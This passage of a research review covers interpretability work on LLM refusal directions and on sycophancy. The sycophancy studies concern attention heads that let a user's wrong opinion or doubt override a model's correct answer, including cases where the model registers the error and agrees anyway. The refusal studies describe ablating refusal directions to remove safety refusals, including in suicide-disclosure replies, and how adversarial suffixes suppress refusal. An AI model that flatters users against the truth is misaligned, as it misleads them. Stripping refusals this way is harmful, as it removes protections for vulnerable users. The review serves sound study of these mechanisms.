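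On this account, an average of the directions for all 11 kinds should work better than any one of those directions, because it keeps s at full strength and reduces each u to an eleventh. Its cosine similarity with s would be 0.96. The researchers built a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. On a pool of prompts from every kind, ablating it turned 70% of refusals into non-refusals in Llama 3 8B, 81% in Gemma and 87% in Qwen.

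About 65% of the prompts in the same pool concerned safety or content policy, yet ablating the main safety direction changed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 12.5% in Qwen and 14.1% in Llama. If safety refusals had collapsed as they did in the other test, more than half of all refusals should have changed. The effect of ablating this direction evidently depends on the test prompts, so the residual 30% to 50% is a rough figure.

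The researchers also looked for the shared component with SAEs. For each of the 11 kinds, at each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features appeared on all 11 lists. Lists this long probably exaggerate the overlap, and most of the kinds were compared against the same harmless prompts. A stricter test used only the ten highest-ranked features for each kind. Adding their average direction still raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, while adding random features had a much weaker effect.

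The differences between the directions seem to affect how the model refuses. Steering Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person produced refusals about being an AI, even when the request was harmful. The direction for incomplete requests mostly made it reply that it did not understand. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where several non-safety directions mostly produced ordinary safety refusals.

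### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The 11-category study also gives evidence about what the usual direction represents. If it tracked only the act of refusing, we would expect about the same vector from comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. In Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10, so much of the usual direction seems to reflect harm or topic. This evidence is weaker because the direction for refused harmless prompts was less consistent from sample to sample. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that such refusals vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, so an average may represent them poorly.

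Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by measuring activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Most earlier work had looked for the refusal direction at the second position. Both activations can draw on the whole request. But all three models tested refused less often without the template tokens that follow the request, with refusals falling from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms largely at those tokens.

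The test relied on prompts that the models handled wrongly. Most harmful requests meet with a refusal and most harmless ones with an answer, so these cannot show which property an activation follows. Harmful requests that the model answered can show this, and so can harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy. At each layer, the researchers computed the average activation for correctly refused harmful requests and for correctly answered harmless ones. They then scored every mishandled prompt:

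score = cosine similarity with the refused harmful average − cosine similarity with the answered harmless average

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that it refused mostly had negative ones, so the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, the pattern reversed and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2 7B, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

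Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these two positions. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Refusal rates alone therefore could not show that the two directions did different things.

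### The reply inversion task

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues needed a question for which more perceived harm should lead to a less refusal-like reply. They gave the model a request and asked whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A model that treats the request as harmless should answer "No", which resembles a refusal. A vector that makes the request seem more harmful should therefore move the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusing should move it towards "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2 7B.

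| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract the refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

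The second and fifth rows are weak evidence, because a vector with no influence on this question would give the same result. The third row is more informative, because subtracting the refusal direction moved the model towards calling a harmless request harmful. If the direction carried the model's judgement of harm, subtracting it should have made the request seem even safer. The result makes sense if the direction promotes negative, refusal-like words. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, and that the refusal direction mainly carries surface-level signals.

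Some of the difference between the two directions may come from where the researchers added them. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template tokens at the end, because it had little effect when they added it only to the request. A vector added right where the model chooses between "No" and "Certainly" can affect that choice directly. The researchers also had to word the question differently for different models, since some responded to the original request instead.

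If models represent harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress one and leave the other. With adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates, the refusal score generally fell, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. The fall in refusal scores fits the suffix experiment in the previous section, in which the refusal component nearly disappeared from the activations. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score too. Further training that made models accept harmful requests hardly changed their harm scores on those requests. These are measurements without interventions, so they show that the harm signal was still readable but not that the model was using it.

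"Harmfulness" may also be too broad a name for the new direction. When Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction per category of risk in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer to "No" for every test request in its category, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for 32% of them. A detector built from the general harmfulness scores also transferred poorly to a new test set. The Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of unsafe texts, depending on the category, but at least 83% in each after the researchers added a small number of examples from that set.

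### How well the split holds in later tests

Later work supports the observation that harm and refusal can be read from different places. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaks at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The two directions are nearly orthogonal at every layer.

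But a low cosine similarity can overstate how separate harm and refusal are. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), an apparent gap between the two came largely from harmless prompts with alarming words, and refusal followed harm closely once the researchers controlled for wording. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless prompts from a collection with this kind of alarming wording.

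Measuring harm at the request's last token can confuse harm with the identity of that token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token's identity explained the amount of the harm direction in 71 of 75 runs. If harmful prompts ended in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, for instance, a difference of means at that position would partly measure punctuation. This makes the position a doubtful place to measure harm, though it would not by itself explain the reply inversion results, in which adding the vector changed the model's answers about harm.

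The inversion task has had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered two models along a harm direction, which flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. When the Llama test was rerun with random directions of the same length for comparison, steering along the harm direction flipped no judgements and pushed replies towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues had found the expected pattern in Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model, so the disagreement could come from the model, the strength of the steering or the lack of a random-direction control. The causal evidence for a separate harm direction is therefore stronger in the Qwen models than in Llama.

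Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether removing refusal damages moral judgement. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left accuracy on moral judgements almost unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%.

A patching experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests why. It paired similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements, and copied between them only the part of the activations in a "moral subspace", a few directions that separate moral from neutral text. In OLMo, this partial patch reproduced 66% of a full patch's effect on the judgement direction but only 24% of its effect on the refusal direction. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. Refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo, but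 on much of what the model also uses to judge right and wrong in Llama. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a closely related difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses rather little to begin with, so the contrast between the two models needs repeating.

### What ablation removes

Ablating "the refusal direction" removes whatever the model represents along the average difference between its activations on two sets of prompts. This includes a component, common to many kinds of refusal, that makes the model more likely to decline. It can also include information about harm or topic, and how much its removal impairs the model's judgement varies between models. Afterwards, the model may still recognise harmful requests, and it may still decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety.

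Among other things, ablation removes vocabulary. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B about its own instructions, such as its system prompt, while adding a vector for the difference between its activations on harmful and neutral prompts. Gemma already declined these questions without the vector, usually by describing itself as a language model. With the vector added, it still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it would "not assist in any illegal or harmful activities".

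The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The harmful-content direction therefore seems to produce its own characteristic wording more strongly than the other direction. Each test used ten prompts, and all the models came from one family, though the main effect also appeared in the 2B version of Gemma.

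Counting refusals by their phrasing can overstate how much an ablation changes behaviour. When Khindkar and Povarova deleted 250 SAE features tied to questions about the model itself, a phrase-based count of refusals on those questions fell from 100% to 35%. But a language model judge, which could also label a reply as a deflection, classified 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections. Most of the apparent drop was a switch from formal refusals to softer ways of not answering.

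The consequences are more serious when a person discloses suicidal thoughts, because a bare refusal can be harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) extracted a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide or self-harm. They ablated it while two models replied to social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts. The model normally refused to engage with at least half of the test posts, so the refusal rates are higher than in ordinary use. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from between 20% and 31%, depending on the dataset, to below 1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost every form of refusal disappeared. Ablating random directions had little effect.

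The direction learned from requests for harmful help caused many of the refusals, even though these posts were not such requests. Goel and colleagues note that this does not show that the models mistook the posts for harmful requests. The direction could respond to the topic, or act on the decision to refuse after another signal has triggered that decision.

Removing the direction made the models engage more but did not improve their replies. The table shows results for posts from a Reddit peer-support forum. A language model scored the replies using a 29-item list of risks, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

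| Model and condition | Explicit refusal | Reply names the suicide or self-harm risk | Reply has at least one flagged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unmodified | 19.7% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, direction ablated | 0.5% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 18.6% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction ablated | 0.0% | 52.6% | 71.9% |

In all six comparisons (two models on three datasets), ablation made the replies less likely to name the risk, and in five it made them more likely to contain a flagged problem. After ablation, about 18% of Phi-4-mini's replies on the Reddit posts still avoided engaging by other means, either deferring to someone else or offering only generic text.

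Goel and colleagues instead put written guidance from clinicians in the prompt, together with labels describing each post. On the Reddit posts, both models then engaged with nearly everyone and always named the risk, and fewer than 3% of replies had a flagged problem. The guidance also lowered the amount of the refusal direction in the activations. When they restored that amount in Phi-4-mini, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but flagged problems rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes that the refusal direction does not capture.

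## How a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose right answer is (D), helium. The model picks (D) when it sees only the question, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". This behaviour is easier to study by patching than refusal is, because the two prompts differ by one sentence and the outcome is a single letter, so nobody has to judge whether a long reply counts as a refusal.

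In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models of about 7 billion parameters questions from MMLU, along with a user's opinion favouring a wrong option chosen at random. The models picked the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures overstate sycophantic agreement because they include questions on which the model would have made the same mistake without the user's opinion. A model that guessed at random would pick the user's option a quarter of the time.

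The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with self-described beginners on 49% of questions and with self-described experts on 46%, and no model's rate varied by more than about 7 points across the three levels of expertise. Wang and colleagues concluded that models do not represent expertise internally, but some of their other results seem to conflict with this. When the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe" instead of "I believe"), agreement fell by 13.6 points on average. With that wording, Llama agreed with beginners on 24% of questions and with experts on 35%, so expertise evidently did affect its answers in some contexts.

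### Where the two runs diverge

To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead in the plain run, and the user's answer pulled ahead in the opinion run. The right answer never gained a strong lead in the opinion run, so the opinion seems to prevent the model from settling on the right answer rather than change an answer it had already reached.

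Wang and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two runs' logit-lens probabilities at each layer. It stayed near zero until the late layers and then rose sharply. They describe a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. But both measurements rely on the logit lens, so the KL divergence is not independent evidence of a deeper change.

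They then patched the layer where the divergence peaked, reported as layer 32 in Llama (the paper also gives around layer 23) and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the plain run's activation into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying the opinion run's activation into the plain run raised agreement to 47%. Patching also worked in both directions in Qwen.

The 47% is close to the rate at which Llama agrees when a user states an opinion, so the patch seems to have transferred nearly the whole effect. One would expect this of any patch at the last layer. The experiment confirms that the two runs end in different states, but it does not show where the opinion first affected the computation.

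### Separating the opinion from the answer

The logit lens detects only information that the model's final step can turn into a word. An opinion could reach the last token earlier in another form, such as a pointer to the user's preferred option. Chen and colleagues call this step opinion registration. They use the term answer retrieval for the later step, in which an answer appears in a form the logit lens can detect.

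To tell the two steps apart, they added a third run with no user opinion and with the letters of two options swapped. Helium keeps its place in the list but is now labelled (B), and hydrogen is labelled (D), so the correct answer is now (B). The opinion run and the label-swapped run both change the output from (D) to (B), but only the opinion run does so because of the user's belief. A component that matters in both runs probably helps to retrieve answers in general, while one that matters only in the opinion run may carry the opinion. Earlier searches for sycophancy heads rarely made this distinction.

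Every prompt ended with the start of the assistant's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter. The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They scored each patch by the normalised logit difference, where 1 means full recovery.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the score jumped, but patches into the opinion run began to work at around layer 12. At layer 14 of the label-swapped run, the last token does not yet hold an answer, so a patch there removes nothing important, and the later layers still use the new labels to answer (B). At the same layer of the opinion run, the last token already holds something that favours (B). The patch overwrites it, which makes the later layers more likely to retrieve helium. The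 opinion therefore has a causal effect several layers before the logit lens can detect any answer.

The layer where retrieval begins depends little on its definition. Chen and colleagues defined the last layer before retrieval as the last one where the median score in the label-swapped run was below 0.1. This was layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B. Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers, and so does the logit lens.

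The control is imperfect because the label-swapped prompt contains no extra sentence. Some early components could respond to any sentence that singles out an option, whether or not it expresses a belief. A prompt that mentions (B) without endorsing it would test for this.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched the output of one attention head at a time, again at the last token. Among the late heads, from layer 17 on, a head's effect in the opinion run had a correlation of 0.85 with its effect in the label-swapped run. These heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Among the early heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and some had a large effect only in the opinion run. The researchers called the ten strongest early heads "opinion heads" and the ten strongest late heads "answer retrieval heads".

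Probing results supported these names. A probe on the opinion heads' outputs could recover the user's wrong answer in the opinion run, but it could not recover the right answer well in either run. A probe on the answer retrieval heads could recover the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

Patching a few opinion heads at once removed most of the model's agreement with the user. The researchers had selected questions on which the model always adopted the user's opinion, so the agreement rate started at 100%. The table shows how far the rate fell and the largest effects of zeroing any single opinion head.

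| Model | Agreement after patching several heads | Largest gain in accuracy with an opinion, one head zeroed | Largest loss of accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The researchers also zeroed the opinion heads cumulatively, starting with those whose removal reduced agreement most and accuracy least. In Llama, zeroing a small set removed most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. The signal was spread over more heads in the other two models.

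Because the model initially agrees 100% of the time, any disturbance can only lower that rate, even one that merely adds noise. The small loss of accuracy on plain questions is evidence against general damage to the model. However, Chen and colleagues do not compare the opinion heads with an equal number of randomly chosen early heads, which would have been a useful check.

The researchers started with 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions and kept those that the model answered correctly, including when two options swapped letters or swapped texts. From these, they kept only the questions on which at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer. If several did, they used the one with the strongest effect. In Llama, only 32.8% of the questions that passed the earlier tests also passed this last one. On the rest, the model gave the right answer whichever wrong option the user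 favoured.

The results therefore describe how a user's opinion changes the model's answer when it does, but not why the answer stays the same on most questions. If the opinion heads carry the same signal on those questions, something else must determine whether the answer changes. Running the same patches on questions where the answer stays the same would help show whether this is the case.

### What the opinion heads carry

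A head that only copied the letter B from the user's sentence would pass many of these tests, so Chen and colleagues changed how the user expressed the opinion and patched every head again. Each row of the table compares the early heads' effects in Llama under two formats. The first three rows use the original format as the reference. The last row compares a second-turn challenge that includes an alternative answer with one that doesn't.

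| What the user does | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads in the two top tens |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open-ended question with no lettered options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Disputes the model's first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong option without using its letter or wording | 0.86 | 8 |
| Disputes the first answer without naming another | 0.27 | 4 |

The third format is the best evidence against copying. The user describes hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without naming it. The opinion and the answer then share no words, yet largely the same heads matter. The researchers also checked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Seven heads in Llama met both of their criteria for an induction head, but none of the ten opinion heads did.

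Another experiment tested whether an opinion head carries the answer itself or only a pointer to something in the prompt. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into the run for an unrelated question. If the head carried the answer, the first question's wrong answer should become more likely in the second run. Answer retrieval heads had this effect. The effect of opinion heads was about a fifth as large, which fits a pointer that means little outside its original prompt. The remaining effect suggests that these heads may also carry some of the answer's content.

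The name "opinion head" may still be too narrow, because the early heads might respond to any answer suggested in the prompt. To compare Llama with its base version, the researchers replaced the user's belief with an unattributed assertion such as "The answer is (B)". Early heads again carried the wrong answer to the last token.

### When the user only expresses doubt

When a user asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, the heads that matter are largely different from those that matter when the user names one, as the last row of the table shows. Chen and colleagues identified heads that reduced sycophantic agreement when the user named an answer but increased it when the user only expressed doubt. After the user expressed doubt, a probe could recover the original correct answer from several of these heads.

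Replacing these heads' outputs with those from before the challenge moved the model back towards the right answer. Their outputs after the challenge must therefore have worked against that answer, even though the heads carry it. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the first answer, which leads the model to choose another option. This explanation combines a causal result with a correlational one. Measuring directly whether each head lowers the right answer's logit would be a stronger test.

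The two sets of ten heads share four, which is half the overlap in the other formats but far more than chance. Llama has 544 heads in the layers before retrieval, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. The finding also rests on only two models. Doubt alone changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of the questions it had passed, Mistral's on 10.7% and Gemma's on 0.8%, which left only 12 usable questions for Gemma.

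Two years earlier, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) had linked this kind of doubt to particular attention heads in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on the output. They replaced each head's output after "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" with its output after "I do think that is true, are you sure?" About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. Ablating the strongest heads in Llama-2-13B reduced apologies from 100% of replies to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures).

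The difference makes sense given how the team found the heads. They scored each patch by comparing the logits of an apology and of "Yes, I'm sure", so they were looking for heads that make the model apologise. But a model can stop apologising and still change its answer. The team then trained only the 64 strongest heads, and the model kept 87% of its initially correct answers, up from 19%. Training 64 randomly chosen heads raised the figure to 74% on average, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the strongest heads.

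Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used probes instead of patching to choose where to intervene. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, challenged the answers with the same kind of doubt, and trained probes to distinguish replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it. They then steered the models away from the directions the probes had learned. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

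| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but random directions account for part of the change in Llama. Random directions lowered the rate by 9 points, a third of the 26.7-point drop from steering with the probes. In Gemma the drop was only 6.3 points. The benefit also carried over unevenly to other tests. On MMLU questions, steering lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma, but in Llama it did no better than the written instruction.

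Information that a probe can decode from the residual stream doesn't necessarily control the model's answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, but steering along directions learned there barely changed how often the model abandoned its answer. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from its training examples, which included the model's second reply and often an apology that revealed the outcome.

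A model that ignored all doubt would miss chances to correct its mistakes. Without steering, Gemma switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of all questions after a challenge, and from a wrong answer to a right one on 11%. Steering raised the accuracy of its second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%, and a calculation from the reported rates suggests that about half of this gain came from extra corrections of wrong first answers. In Llama, nearly all of the gain came from keeping right answers.

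Genadi and colleagues also found that the heads with the most accurate probes attended strongly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own concession. This is consistent with the idea that some heads carry information about the doubt to where the model writes its second answer. But the team selected heads by probe accuracy, not by their individual effects, so these may not be the heads that suppress the right answer in the patching study.

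### Pressure from other models

In systems that combine several models, the mistaken opinion can come from another model. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions from MMLU and showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. They used only questions for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 without these arguments.

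With the arguments in the prompt, that probability fell by 0.764 on average. The researchers then copied the last token's residual stream from the run without arguments, one layer at a time. This restored none of the loss at layers 10 to 12, 38% (0.289) at layer 14, 87% at layer 16, and about 97% from layer 18 onwards. The change therefore builds up between layers 14 and 18. Chen and colleagues studied the same model with different questions and a different kind of pressure, and found that the opinion signal began to matter at around layer 12 and retrieval started at layer 17. The two experiments thus point to nearly the same part of the network. They also suggest that the late layers patched by Wang and colleagues hold the result of a process that started much earlier.

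Kumarappan and Mujoo next patched the attention and MLP outputs separately within this range. Only patching attention had a measurable effect, which again agrees with the results on opinion heads. But at layers 15 to 18, copying the whole residual stream had 5 to 10 times the effect of copying what a single layer added, so no single layer produces most of the effect.

The effect of the arguments depended on how they reached the model. The researchers counted an answer as flipped if the activation at layer 25 was closer to the typical activation for the wrong letter than to that for the right one. By this measure, a single insistent user flipped 44% of answers, and the three models' arguments, quoted in the user's message, flipped 76%. The same arguments flipped 98% when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns or as the result of a tool call. Much of the effect came from a closing sentence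 saying that all three perspectives agreed. Three unnamed perspectives flipped 36% of answers without that sentence and 81% with it.

Replacing one of the three models with a dissenter who argued for the right answer cut the rate from 76% to 5%. Patching showed that, with the dissenter present, the activations in layers 14 to 18 stayed close to those of the run without pressure. A dissenter seems to prevent the internal change rather than correct for it later.

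The researchers argue that pressure suppresses features that are active without it, rather than switching on a special sycophancy circuit. They took the 100 SAE features at layer 19 that pressure had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the wrong answer that the three models favoured fell by 21.9 points. Resetting only the weakened features lowered it by 15.6 points, while resetting only the strengthened ones had almost no effect. But the right answer gained only 3.5 points, and most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options.

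This result may not conflict with the finding that opinion heads add a signal, because the two experiments examined different stages. By layer 19, the model has already begun to retrieve the wrong answer, which alone could explain why features connected with the right one are weak. A signal added at layers 12 to 16 could therefore lead to suppressed features at layer 19. Resetting features at layers 14 to 16 would be a better test of how the user's opinion begins to affect the model.

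Both teams also asked whether training a model to be a helpful assistant causes the problem. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and chat versions of four model families under three kinds of pressure. The base version flipped at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest early heads in the chat version of Llama were also among the top ten in the base version. But these ten heads had more than twice the effect in the chat version (0.116 against 0.051 on the normalised scale), while the answer retrieval heads hardly changed.

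Both results indicate that the basic mechanism exists before this training. They differ on whether the training makes the problem worse, but one is a rate of flipped answers under group pressure, and the other is the strength of individual heads on questions where the model gives in. A model could have stronger opinion heads and still give in less often if its preference for the right answer had also grown.

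### A few heads or many

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose in *Gotta Catch them all* that sycophancy comes in several modes, which looks incompatible with an explanation based on a handful of opinion heads. They had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing one of four people: a warm person who values harmony, a charming person who wants approval, an anxious person who avoids conflict, or a balanced person who served as the baseline.

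From layer 14 onwards, a probe could tell the modes apart perfectly, while a language model judge that saw only the replies named the right character 57.8% of the time. Each character's description was in the prompt, which made the modes easier for the probe to separate. When the descriptions were removed and only the situation suggested a mode, a probe still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. The researchers acknowledge that it may have picked up patterns in how the situations were worded.

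Jain and colleagues then zeroed attention heads and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Zeroing the ten most important heads together had 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer for the warm character, and 1.6% and 1.7% for the other two. Zeroing a smaller group of six heads together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that other heads can compensate (self-repair). They conclude that the computation is widely distributed.

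Chen and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B, where patching ten heads reduced agreement from 100% to 23%. The two studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Chen and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Dropping a right answer to match a user's wrong one | Replying in character as an agreeable person |
| Heads searched | All heads before answer retrieval | 96 heads in six layers |
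| Intervention | Copy in outputs from the run without an opinion | Set outputs to zero |
| Measure | How often the model gives the user's answer | Change in all next-token probabilities, relative to zeroing a layer |
| Effect of ten heads | Agreement falls from 100% to 23% | 1.6% to 4.4% |

The choice of measure alone can make the same intervention look large or small. Suppose that a model gives hydrogen a probability of 0.55 and helium 0.45, and that an intervention reverses the two. The answer changes, but the KL divergence is only

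0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02

Zeroing the ten heads produced divergences of 0.05 to 0.07, which could reverse a close decision but not a firm one. Changing the probabilities of two options from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of about 1.76. Even zeroing a whole layer produced less than that for the warm character, about 1.6 as implied by the reported percentages.

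Comparing any group of heads with a whole layer also makes the heads look minor. Zeroing a layer disrupts grammar, topic and everything else the model needs to predict the next word, most of which is unrelated to sycophancy. Patching between two prompts that differ by one sentence leaves all of that intact. A few heads could therefore be the main route by which a user's opinion reaches the answer while doing only a tiny part of the model's computation at that point.

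For these reasons the two findings are compatible, but neither confirms the other. The description of an agreeable character affects every word of the reply, so playing that character could plausibly involve far more of the network than a single mistaken letter does. A direct test would be to take the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in Gemma and patch them between the agreeable characters and the balanced one. If the replies hardly changed, the heads would be specific to stated answers rather than a general mechanism for agreeing with people.

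The evidence for sparse opinion heads comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on factual questions where one user states one opinion. The number of heads needed varied across these models. Chen and colleagues leave open whether larger models work the same way and whether the same heads matter in longer, open-ended conversations. Monitoring opinion heads in another model would require finding them again, with a separate search for the heads that respond to doubt alone.

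## Whether an agreeing model registers that the user is wrong

When a model agrees with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have missed the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) calls these explanations "blind agreement" and "registered-but-overridden", and argues for the second.

Researchers could test whether an agreeing model registers a user's error by deleting the components it uses to recognise false statements. If the model doesn't register the error, the deletion should make it worse at true-or-false questions but leave it agreeing with users as often as before. If it does, the error signal may be reducing agreement, so deleting the components should make the model agree more, and strengthening the signal should make it agree less.

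If a model agrees without registering the user's error, the failure is one of competence, and developers would have to train the model to check what users tell it. If the model already registers the error, they would need to change how later layers use that signal, and an auditor could try to read the signal as a warning.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey looked for an error signal in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each kind of prompt has one version with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The two tasks use different questions, so a head cannot rank high on both just by responding to the same names.

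For each attention head and each task, Pandey computed

importance = length of (average output with a wrong answer − average output with the correct answer)

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 attention heads, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 15 for factual falsehood. Two random sets of 15 would share about one head. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the factual task with one that required no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15.

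This score measures how much a head's output changes, not how much that change affects the answer. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. An overlap of 3 is still well above the roughly 0.2 expected by chance. But the output-change score, which takes less compute, had given an overlap of 21 out of 32 in the same Llama model, so it may exaggerate how much the tasks share in the models too large for head-by-head patching.

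Two tasks could also use the same heads but connect them differently, so Pandey used path patching to test single connections from one head to another or directly to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993. Correlations stayed above 0.97 when Pandey added prompts that order the model to lie, and the pattern recurred in Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. A few very strong connections can produce correlations this high, but only if they are the same connections in each task.

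The similarity is less surprising given the prompts, because "Am I correct?" and "true or false?" both require the model to judge a claim. In the experiments on opinion heads in the previous section, the model instead had to choose its own answer after the user stated a view.

### What silencing the shared heads does

Pandey next set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions moved only from 69% to 70%.

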